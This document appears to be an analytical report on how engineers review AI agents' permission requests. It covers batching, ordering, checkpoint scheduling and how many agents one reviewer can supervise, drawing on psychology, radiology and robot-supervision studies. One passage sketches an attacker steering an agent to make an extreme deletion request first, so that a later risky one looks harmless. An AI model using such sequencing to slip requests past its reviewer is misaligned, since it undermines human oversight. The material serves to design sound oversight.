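Psychologists call these two situations separate and joint evaluation. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee showed that people's preferences can reverse between them. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee argued that the number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas a torn cover is easy to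 recognise as a defect.

The comparison helped the buyers notice something that matters in a dictionary. It should also help the engineer judge quantities whose normal range she doesn't know, such as the price of a run or the number of records an agent wants to change.

Comparison can also mislead her into judging which request is better when she should judge whether either is acceptable. Suppose two agents each want to delete a folder, one with a week-old backup and the other with no backup. The first deletion may look safe beside the second, although it could still destroy a week of work.

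A request can include its own point of comparison, such as the cost of similar runs last month, so that the reviewer can judge it without seeing other requests. Requests that have to meet a fixed standard, like deletions, could then appear one at a time. A company could test whether neighbouring requests affect decisions by showing the same deletion alone to a random half of its engineers and beside a worse one to the other half.

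### Deciding one at a time or as a set

Choice bracketing is how a person divides up a series of decisions. Under broad bracketing she considers them as one problem, and under narrow bracketing she considers each on its own.

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks for three class meetings. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% when they chose each snack on the day. In *Diversification Bias* (1995), Daniel Read and George Loewenstein described a similar result with children at Halloween. Children who picked two sweets at one house all took one of each kind. Only about half did so when they picked one sweet at each of two neighbouring houses, although both sweets went into the same bag.

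Deciding on requests together can reveal a total risk that people would otherwise miss. If each of twenty changes has a 1% chance of breaking the payment server, each may seem acceptable on its own, but the chance that at least one breaks it is about 18% if the risks are independent. An engineer who approves the changes one by one over a day may never add up the risks.

The experiments with snacks and sweets suggest that a reviewer might also seek variety for its own sake. If three procurement agents ask which of two suppliers to use, she may split the orders when she sees the questions together, even if one supplier is better for all three. Splitting them is sensible if she is worried that a supplier will fail, but not if she does it only because it feels balanced. This is only a guess, because choosing snacks is very different from choosing suppliers. A company could test it by giving some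 reviewers the supplier questions together and others the same questions hours apart, then comparing how often each group splits the orders. A package could show the total risk or cost at the top and still ask for each decision separately.

### Balancing the day's answers

People may also try to keep a balance across unrelated decisions. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) analysed 9,323 interviews with applicants to an American business school. The 31 interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants per interviewing day and scored each from 1 to 5. An applicant's merits don't depend on who else was interviewed that day, but interviewers gave lower scores after giving high ones.

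When the average score so far that day was one standard deviation (0.75 points) higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. That effect is small, given that scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, but an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the admissions test, to make up for it.

One possible explanation is a contrast effect, in which an ordinary applicant looks weak after a brilliant one. Simonsohn and Gino argue against this because a contrast effect should be at least as visible in the interviewers' ratings of specific qualities, such as communication skills, and earlier ratings had no reliable effect on those. The effect on overall scores also grew during the day, as one would expect if interviewers were trying to end the day with a normal mix of scores. Applicants' test scores and work experience showed no matching pattern, so the school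 had probably not alternated strong and weak applicants.

Gino, who supplied the data files for this paper, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where her co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, Simonsohn wrote that he believed nobody had tampered with the files. Nine of the ten had matching creation and last-edit times, and he confirmed that many of the students named in them had attended the school. But he could not check the files against the original records because the admissions office no longer had access to those.

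*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2014) reports a similar tendency among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical results makes the opposite result more likely. After a coin lands heads three times, another head is as likely as ever, but many people feel that tails is due. A judge who thinks this way may hesitate to grant asylum to several applicants in a row, even if all of them qualify.

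The bias against making the same decision twice in a row is slight, according to a summary PBS published in *how gamblers fallacy affects your decision making*. Chen and colleagues report that it is stronger after longer runs of the same decision, when consecutive cases are similar or close together in time, and among people with less experience or less incentive to be accurate. They consider quotas and a wish to treat everyone fairly less likely explanations, but they can't completely rule out a contrast effect.

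A package of similar requests creates several of these conditions at once. The bias would probably not make the engineer suspicious after a long run of approvals, because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and she expects such runs. But a run of rejections would seem odd to her. If an agent misunderstands its task and sends four bad requests in a row, she may begin to feel that she is being too strict and approve the fourth. Such runs are likely, since one misunderstanding can affect everything an agent does afterwards.

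Mixing requests from several agents in random order would break up these runs, but she would have to recall a different context for each request. When requests share a context, it may be better to keep them together and offer to pause the agent after a second rejection. Random order is still useful for measurement because it lets a company compare her answers to similar requests that happened to follow an approval or a rejection. Otherwise, a run of rejections may only mean that one agent was doing badly.

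If contrast matters, an agent's moderately risky request could look harmless just after an extreme one. An attacker might exploit this by having the agent first ask to delete a whole database and then to copy one table. Showing the second request on its own, in a later session, would remove most of the contrast.

### Accuracy when doctors read in batches

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. The doctor or other specialist who reads it clears her or recalls her for further tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so readers, like reviewers of permission requests, search long series of harmless cases for a rare dangerous one. Clearing a woman who has cancer is like approving a dangerous command, and recalling a healthy woman is like rejecting a harmless one.

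*Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compares mammograms read in uninterrupted batches with those read between other work. Readers recalled 9.98% of women in batches and 11.3% when interrupted. With tomosynthesis, a technique that images the breast in layers, the rates were 6.98% and 8.30%. Cancer detection rates did not differ reliably, but the batches included only about 80 detected cancers, so the comparison can't rule out a detection rate a fifth lower in batches. The study also did not randomly assign mammograms to the two methods.

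In another comparison, radiologists read 3,441 mammograms while the patients waited and 3,932 later in a batch. They recalled significantly more women when the patient was waiting, according to AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification*. The study's radiologists note that immediate reading also adds time demands and disrupts schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, radiologists at a Boston hospital switched from immediate to batch reading. AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates* reports that recalls fell, especially among readers who had previously recalled the most women, while cancer detection stayed similar.

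These comparisons suggest that an engineer might reject fewer harmless requests if she answered them in a session instead of while coding, but they provide little evidence that she would catch more of the dangerous ones.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger experiment on the order of cases within a batch. Two people read every mammogram in England's screening programme. Laboratory studies had suggested that readers miss more as a session goes on, so two readers following the same order would both be least alert when reading the same women's mammograms. The researchers therefore randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders.

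Pairs of readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The programme recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively, and the readers disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48%. Reversing the order made practically no difference, so a company that has two people check its agents' riskiest requests has little reason to expect a benefit from having them work in opposite orders.

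The likely reason is that readers didn't get worse at finding cancer as they went through a batch. Individual readers' recall rates fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth, while their chance of finding a cancer hardly changed. The median batch had only 35 cases, but readers often went through several without a break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial's records to follow readers for up to 200 cases, and also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a woman being cleared.

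In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) studied 2.9 million readings in Norway and found a less reassuring pattern. In the table, "early" means the start of a session in England and the tenth case in Norway, and "late" means the 200th case in England and the 150th in Norway.

| Country and measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| England: women the reader recalled | 4.66% | 3.24% |
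| England: average time per case | 73.7 s | 55.1 s |
| Norway: readings with a false alarm | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Norway: share of cancers the reader caught | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| Norway: median time per case | 35 s | 23 s |

In England, the share of cancers that readers caught did not change reliably. The Norwegian figures leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. Norwegian radiologists could also sort their cases, and coworkers sometimes told them about suspicious ones, so Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases of each batch. The English evidence is stronger because the trial reversed the order of many batches. Recalls fell during the session in either order, so the fall did not happen simply because the women at the end of a list were healthier.

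Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think both results could come from a change in the decision threshold, which is how suspicious a reader must be before recalling a woman. As a session continues, readers may demand clearer signs of cancer without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. A higher threshold mostly spares healthy women from recall if readers had been recalling many women with only faint signs, but it also causes readers to miss cancers if they were already more selective.

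In the English trial, about four of every five recalled women did not have cancer, so readers had many unnecessary recalls they could cut. An engineer who rejects only 3% of requests may make far fewer unnecessary rejections. If her threshold for rejecting requests rises during a session, she could start approving dangerous ones she would have rejected at the beginning.

Showing risky requests first would let the reviewer judge them while her threshold for flagging is lowest. Even a short break may lower it again. Mammogram readers in England started with a recall rate of 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, close to the 5% after at least eight hours away. The lower threshold brought more false alarms but no more detected cancers. A company could test this order on agents' requests by planting the same dangerous request first in some packages and last in others, chosen at random.

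The Norwegian results also give a rough estimate of when to limit a package's size. Between the tenth and the 150th case, readers raised 11 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings, but they also caught a smaller share of cancers. With 4.6 cancers per 1,000, that means about 0.12 more missed cancers, or one for roughly every 90 false alarms avoided. Suppose the tradeoff were the same for agents' requests and each needless rejection wasted 5 minutes. Avoiding 90 needless rejections would save 450 minutes but let through one more dangerous command, which lost 600 minutes in the earlier example. A size limit would then be worthwhile, but not if the damage took only 10 minutes to repair.

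The numbers for agents' requests are unknown. Unlike most engineers, the English readers had formal training, had to read at least 5,000 cases a year and were audited regularly. The engineer's packages of four are also far smaller than the batches in either country. A size limit matters more for someone who does little except answer agents, and a company could set one by comparing how many planted requests she catches in packages of 10, 50 and 150.

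### Speed and the choice of order

Readers in both countries worked faster as the session went on. English readers were 25% faster by the 200th case, but half of that gain came in the first 20 cases. EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis* describes a more recent study that also found faster reading and fewer false positives. Some of the added speed may reduce accuracy, since Backmann and colleagues estimate that shorter reading times accounted for 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers.

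For an engineer with four requests in a package, the gain from getting into a rhythm is probably small.

When people can choose which request in a queue to answer next, they may not follow the order they were given. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) examined this choice in 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Doctors who departed from their assigned order tended to pick cases that were similar to one another or that they expected to finish quickly.

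The system assigned cases to doctors' queues at random, so some queues happened to offer more opportunities to group similar cases or pick short ones. The researchers used these differences to estimate the effect of reordering. Simply comparing doctors' reading times would be misleading, because doctors who take cases out of order may have harder cases or busier days.

Reordering cases increased the doctors' reading time by 13%, according to Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, and the practice could have saved an estimated 2,494 hours a year by keeping to the assigned order. Experienced doctors lost less time. Picking the shortest cases first was particularly slow. Doctors also lost time when they grouped similar cases themselves, although they saved some when similar cases happened to follow each other.

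In additional estimates in their online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues found that a case of the same type as the previous one took about 1% less time if it was simply next in line. Taking a case out of order added 5% to 11%, depending on the statistical model, and choosing a similar one reduced this by only about 2 percentage points. Similar cases seem to be quicker in succession, but searching for them takes more time than it saves.

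For agents, this suggests that the software should group the requests and the engineer should answer them in the order listed. If choosing the order herself made each 2-minute answer take 13% longer, she would lose about 16 seconds per request, or 10 minutes on a day with forty requests. She would probably lose less per request with only four to look through. A company could let her choose the order on randomly selected days and compare her total time with other days, including time spent looking through the queue.

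Reviewers may also choose work for reasons mostly unrelated to its importance. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* reports that low-priority scans that paid well for the effort had much shorter turnaround times, mainly because radiologists picked them up sooner. An engineer who can choose freely might likewise clear the easy requests and leave a difficult one that is blocking an agent. Ibanez and colleagues studied speed, so their results don't show whether doctors who choose their own order make more accurate diagnoses.

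### A trial with agents' requests

A company could directly test how packaging and order affect accuracy by planting dangerous requests that can't run and randomly choosing whether each appears alone, first in a package or last in one. It would also need to plant similar harmless requests, to tell whether engineers had become more careful or were just rejecting more.

If engineers catch 60% of planted dangers shown alone and 50% of those shown at the end of a package, the company would need about 385 planted dangers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten engineers who each see four a day would get through all 770 in about 20 working days. In practice it would take longer, because one engineer's answers tend to resemble each other, so eighty answers from her provide less information than eighty from different people. Testing the first position in a package as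 well would require another 385.

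## Ordering decisions that depend on each other

The order of requests in a package can affect how the engineer judges each one. When one answer bears on another question, the order also affects how many questions she has to answer.

Suppose an agent moving customer records to a new database asks its supervisor whether to move closed accounts too. If she says no, the agent no longer needs to ask who may view them. If she says yes, the agent has to change its planned question about Tuesday night's switchover, which would take six hours with the extra records instead of two. If she adds that the auditors still use the old database, she has also settled whether the agent may shut it down.

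### Drawing the dependencies

An agent can keep track of these links in a dependency graph, a diagram with a point for each question and an arrow from each question to those that depend on it. In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, Yoon and Lee (2026) draw such graphs for the questions an agent might ask before it researches a report. They add an arrow when the answer to one question can change whether or how the agent should ask another, not merely because the two share a topic.

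*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws an arrow from one of an agent's steps to a later one only if deleting the earlier step would change the later step's conclusion. Similarly, two questions need an arrow between them only if the engineer's answer to the earlier one could change the wording of the later one or whether the agent asks it.

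| Question | Depends on | Questions that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Should closed accounts move too? | – | B, C, D, E, F |
| B. How many years of them? | A | F |
| C. Should the agent hide the customers' names? | A | – |
| D. Who may view them? | A | – |
| E. When should the agent delete them? | A | – |
| F. On which night should the switchover happen? | A, B | – |
| G. What should the new database be called? | – | – |

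The agent can ask A and G immediately, B to E once it has the answer to A, and F last. It should start with A, because five other questions depend on it and none depend on G.

Counting questions is a crude measure, though, because a question without follow-ups can still determine most of the work. A better measure is the chance that the agent would guess wrong multiplied by the work it would then have to redo. If it has a 60% chance of guessing wrong about closed accounts and would have to redo two hours of work, the expected loss is 72 minutes. It may well guess the wrong database name, but renaming the database takes five minutes.

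Yoon and Lee trained two versions of a small language model to ask questions, one on sample conversations with the questions in dependency order and the other on conversations with them in random order. On 45 test requests, the first version captured 42.5% of what mattered to the user, weighted by importance, and the second captured 36.1%. The first version also asked 4.1 questions per request, compared with 12.0 for a strong competing method, but it could look up some answers in a memory of the user, so we can't attribute the whole difference to question order. The result is evidence that dependency order helps a model learn what to ask, but because another language model played the users, it doesn't show that people give better answers in that order.

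### One question that may raise four more

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the engineer says yes to moving closed accounts, which would raise questions B to E. As before, each session takes 10 minutes of her time, plus 2 minutes for each answer. Leaving F and G aside, the agent can ask the remaining questions in three ways.

| How the agent asks | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then the other four in a second session if she says yes | 10 + 2 + 0.6 × (10 + 8) | 22.8 min |
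| All five in one package | 10 + 10 | 20 min |
| One package that reveals the other four only after a yes | 10 + 2 + 0.6 × 8 | 16.8 min |

With two sessions, she never answers a pointless question, but she will probably be interrupted twice. If she gets all five questions in a flat package, she wastes 8 minutes whenever she answers no to A. The third method avoids both problems. It works like an online form that asks for a spouse's name only if the person is married.

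Two sessions are better than the flat package only if

p × S < (1 − p) × k × a

Here p is the probability of a yes, S is the time the reviewer loses by stopping for a session, k is the number of follow-up questions and a is the time per answer. The left side is the expected time lost by stopping for a second session, and the right side is the expected time wasted on pointless questions. In this example, S would have to be below about 5.3 minutes, which is plausible for a reviewer who does little except answer agents. If she loses 1 minute per stop and needs 5 minutes per answer, two sessions take 18.6 minutes on average and the flat package takes 26. These figures leave out the time the agent spends waiting for the second session.

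Revealing questions one by one works only if the agent can write them in advance. If it has to examine the closed accounts before it knows what to ask, it needs a second session. The number of questions to prepare can also grow quickly. If the engineer answers ten yes-or-no questions in a row and each answer leads to a different next question, the agent has to write 1,023 questions. The engineer may also learn that a yes always brings more questions, and start saying no to save time.

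In a live conversation, the agent needs to write only the next question. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to clarify research requests this way. It uses a graph in which an arrow connects two questions when one becomes meaningful only after the other has been answered. Part of the agent's training score depends on how many questions it asks at once, with full marks for one, half for two and none for more. This scoring makes sense while the person is still in the conversation, because each further question takes only the time needed to answer it. But if the agent works for twenty minutes between questions, the person has to start a new session to answer each one.

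### Checkpoints in a chain of steps

The agent's steps depend on each other too. If it copies the wrong records in step two, steps three to nine may build on the mistake. Plan approval can't prevent this, because the agent may carry out a good plan badly. A checkpoint after every step would catch the mistake early but take a lot of the engineer's time. With a single check at the end, the agent might have to redo almost everything.

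Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to put the checkpoints. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and editing an image. Most participants followed the same cycle. They confirmed whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected that step by telling the agent what to do instead, and the agent redid it and everything after it.

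Let V(i) be the expected time to finish the task when the person has verified the first i steps. If the next checkpoint comes after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ q(m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The person needs time c to confirm the result, d to inspect one step and f to explain a correction, and the agent needs r to redo one step. P is the probability that all steps since the last checkpoint are right, and q(m) is the probability that the first error is in step m.

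If every step is right, the work continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, the person inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Only the steps before m then count as verified. V(i) is the minimum of T(i, j) over all choices of j, and is zero once the last step has passed its check. Zhou and colleagues also allow each of the times to vary by step. They drop f when choosing checkpoints, because somebody has to correct every error whatever the schedule.

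Since each value depends on later ones, the calculation starts at the end of the task and works backward. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. If only step five is left, the only possible checkpoint comes after it, so

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)) = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.5

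V(4) appears on both sides because the agent may get the step wrong again. With steps four and five left, checking after each step takes 3.1 units on average, while checking once after both takes 2.4, so the single check is better. The same comparison for the earlier steps gives the rest of the schedule.

| Next step to run | Best next checkpoint | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
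| 4 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The person should therefore check after step two and, if all is well, wait until the end to check again. If she finds that step two went wrong, the agent redoes it and she checks next after step three. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable and all the others depend on them.

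A more reliable agent needs fewer checks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image edit, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, and only one at the end if it gets 99% right. When they placed the best number of checks at random points, the process was only slightly slower than with the calculated schedule, so a company that gets the number about right may not need the full calculation.

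Some tasks branch instead of forming a chain. For these, *Sherlock* (2025) gives a rule for placing automatic checks when there are too few to cover every step. The rule prioritizes the final step, then the initial steps, then those that combine the most inputs. Human checkpoints could follow the same rule, though it is based on errors that automated workflows made on benchmarks.

### Intermediate checks in an experiment

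Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised an agent that filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.7 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

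The agent was a simulation that replayed prepared steps, with a fixed error rate for each kind of task. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant the schedule used the right error rates. A company would have to estimate these rates, and they could change whenever it updated the agent.

Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. At the model's error rates, about a third of such tasks would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow them down. Others would have several errors, and the checks would save more time. The 13.54% therefore does not estimate the average saving in ordinary use.

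Participants also had nothing to do between checks except watch a "working" screen, and 78% of the total time was the agent's own running time. But the engineer would lose 10 minutes of concentration at each extra stop. In the image-editing task, the agent makes about 1.2 errors on average, and even an error in the first step adds less than 3 minutes of inspecting and redoing. Perfectly placed checkpoints would save her about 3 minutes at most, so she should check once, at the end.

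The result is different when the steps are long. If an hour of delay is as bad as losing 6 minutes of her time, a separate 12-minute stop is worthwhile if it saves at least two hours of redone work on average. Checking during a session she is already holding adds only 2 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it saves at least 20 minutes of redone work on average. Checkpoints on long tasks should therefore coincide with her regular sessions where possible.

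The model also assumes that one wrong step spoils every later step and that the reviewer recognises an error when she sees the result. Neither is always true. A misspelled column name may affect nothing else, so the agent can repair that step alone and an early check saves less. In Zhou and colleagues' observations of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Sometimes it wasn't clear what counted as wrong, as when an agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. If the engineer misses an error at a checkpoint, those steps still count as verified in the model, so she will look in the wrong place first when the problem shows up later.

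The formula measures losses only in time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a checkpoint before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. If step six of the migration deletes the old records, the engineer should check the copy after step five, even if the formula puts the check at step nine.

### How long a missing answer stays useful

A checkpoint can reveal that the agent misunderstood its instructions, but only after it has done some of the work. How much a late answer helps depends on what information was missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it normally needs. The agents could not ask for the information themselves. The study used four language models and more than 6,000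 runs.

The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal is missing, the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, such as a spreadsheet file. When an input is missing, it doesn't know where to find the data, and when a constraint is missing, it doesn't know a rule it should follow.

| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
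|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with software tools: goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tasks with software tools: input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repairs: goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repairs: input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repairs: constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On the short tasks, which take only 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal 10% of the way through, after the first or second action, was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it halfway through gave almost no benefit. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half of the task. They think a missing input does less damage than a missing goal because an agent can partly make up for it by exploring, such as by searching a database for the right table.

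They also claim that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their figures don't support this as a general rule. In the code repairs, every kind of answer in the table still helped when it came after 90% of the expected actions. On the short tasks, a late answer about inputs was followed by fewer successes than no answer, but the difference was about two cases out of 28. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made little visible difference.

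Gulati and colleagues measure delay in agent actions rather than hours, so if the agent stops as soon as it asks, the answer arrives at the same stage of the work whether the engineer takes a minute or a day to reply. A question about the goal should therefore usually be a blocking request and reach her soon. A question about inputs can more often wait for her next session while the agent explores.

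Agents may not follow this order unprompted. In 300 sessions on the company tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and its first one came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better. It is also unclear how much the late questions hurt, because timing had mattered least on these tasks.

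### When the order breaks down

An answer can become outdated when a later answer changes the situation. Suppose the engineer tells the agent to hide the names in closed accounts (question C) and lets all support staff view those accounts (question D). The next day, she decides the names should stay visible. She might no longer want all support staff to see the accounts, but the graph has no arrow from C to D, so the agent won't ask her again. Tying an approval to the exact text of a request doesn't help, because the text of D hasn't changed.

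*DRILS* (2026) applies dependency graphs to a similar problem in software requirements. Language models receive the graph and a proposed change, and work out which other requirements the change affects. The graph also records which requirements restrict each other, because when one changes, somebody has to check whether the other is still valid. When one of the engineer's answers changes, an agent could likewise follow the arrows from it and treat every answer they lead to as open until it has checked whether that answer still holds.

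A missing arrow is more dangerous here than an unnecessary one, because the agent goes on using a permission the engineer would no longer give, whereas an unnecessary arrow only means she spends 2 minutes confirming an answer that was still right. It may be best to ignore doubtful arrows when choosing the order of questions but follow them when an answer changes.

Some questions depend on each other in a circle. The best night for the switchover depends on how many years of closed accounts the agent has to copy, but the engineer may want to choose the number of years based on which nights are free. The graphs used by Yoon and Lee and by Luo and colleagues cannot contain circles, so they offer no order for such questions. The agent can instead combine the questions into one choice between complete options, such as two years of accounts and a switchover on Tuesday, or ten years and a switchover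 on Saturday. It has to select a few sensible combinations in advance, because four possible periods and seven nights would give the engineer 28 options.

The engineer may not yet be able to answer the question that most of the work depends on. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of somebody who wants a poem about an animal and realises only after reading a draft about a dog that she wants it to be about a pet. Asking her "what type of pet?" at that point doesn't help, because she hasn't formed that preference yet. *Asking What Matters* (2026) requires a good question to be one that affects the task and that the user can realistically answer. A small model trained on both criteria matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions.

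The advice to settle the goal first is harder to follow when the person doesn't yet know the answer. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, the missing information was always complete and correct, whereas a real person may guess. If the sales-report agent asks whether to organise the report by region or by product, the engineer may pick one just to get the agent moving, and the agent will then build thirty tables on her guess. Letting her answer "not sure yet" would be better. The agent could then make a rough version of each from one week of sales, show her both and ask again.

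## Several agents that share one reviewer

When several agents depend on the engineer, the rest have to wait while she answers one of them. Beyond a certain number of agents, adding another increases the waiting more than the work done. Researchers who study robot supervision have tried to calculate that number.

### How many agents one person can serve

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again.

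fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 4 minutes of the reviewer's time, the fan-out (the number of agents one reviewer can handle) is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While one agent works for 20 minutes, the reviewer can serve five others.

The engineer spends 12 minutes on each separate request, including the interruption, so she could supervise at most 20/12 + 1 = 2.7 agents, and only if she did no other work.

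A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If the agents worked at half speed, the limit would rise from 6 to 11, but eleven slow agents would produce no more than six fast ones. Giving an agent more detailed instructions can also lower the limit. If it then works for 40 minutes but each interaction takes 10, the limit falls to 5.

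Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and telling it what to do. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows, so an interaction time measured with one agent will probably be too low for six. Neglect time is easy to overestimate. When Olsen and Wood timed how long simulated robots could make progress alone, the results were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. People stepped in early if they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it shorter goals if they didn't trust it.

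The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct it as follows:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 4 minutes of waiting per request, the limit in the example falls from 6 to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft and change their plans when something unexpected happened. An aircraft might wait because the operator was busy with another one or had not noticed that it needed help. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy. Including both kinds of waiting lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of aircraft one operator can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% when the software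 armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence, but a dashboard that forecasts the engineer's workload could distract her in the same way.

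The correction makes sense for unnoticed problems, because the operator was doing nothing else while the aircraft waited. It is harder to justify for queueing. If an agent waits because the reviewer is helping another one, the formula counts the reviewer's time twice, once as interaction with the other agent and once as waiting for this one. Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so one value can't be right for both three agents and ten.

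Queueing theory gives the wait for a given number of agents. The figures in the table hold if the times follow exponential distributions with averages of 20 and 4 minutes and the reviewer notices every request.

| Agents | Share of her time spent on requests | Average wait before she starts on a request | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
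| 6 | 81% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 min | 4.9 |

Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent, because the others mostly wait for the reviewer. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, four agents would be a sensible limit here. Running more does little harm if idle agents cost almost nothing and the reviewer doesn't feel obliged to keep up.

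### Search, ask or work on

An agent that lacks a fact can sometimes find it without asking the reviewer, which leaves her free for the other agents. The model by Wang and colleagues includes this option, whereas fan-out assumes that only the reviewer can get an agent going again.

Each agent has one task, such as choosing a supplier, and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It may also have other work that doesn't depend on the answer. Time passes in equal periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of work. A central program controls all the agents, and each period goes as follows:

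1. The program decides which questions to send, before it knows whether the reviewer is available.
2. If she is available, she answers at most one waiting question, which the program chooses.
3. Each agent searches, does other work or waits.
4. Any answers and search results arrive. If a search succeeds, the program withdraws that agent's pending question.

Each search, notification and answer carries a penalty, as does each period in which a task is unfinished. Unfinished tasks carry a higher penalty if they are urgent. The program is designed to minimise the expected total penalty.

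An agent doesn't know whether the information is in its records, and each failed search makes this less likely. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = p × s × (1 − s)ᵏ / [1 − p + p × (1 − s)ᵏ]

Here p is the initial probability that the information is in the records, and s is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four.

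### When one agent should ask

Suppose an agent with these chances has no other work left. Delay costs 1 unit per period, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the reviewer is available in half of all periods. If the agent has already asked and she is away, another search is worthwhile if

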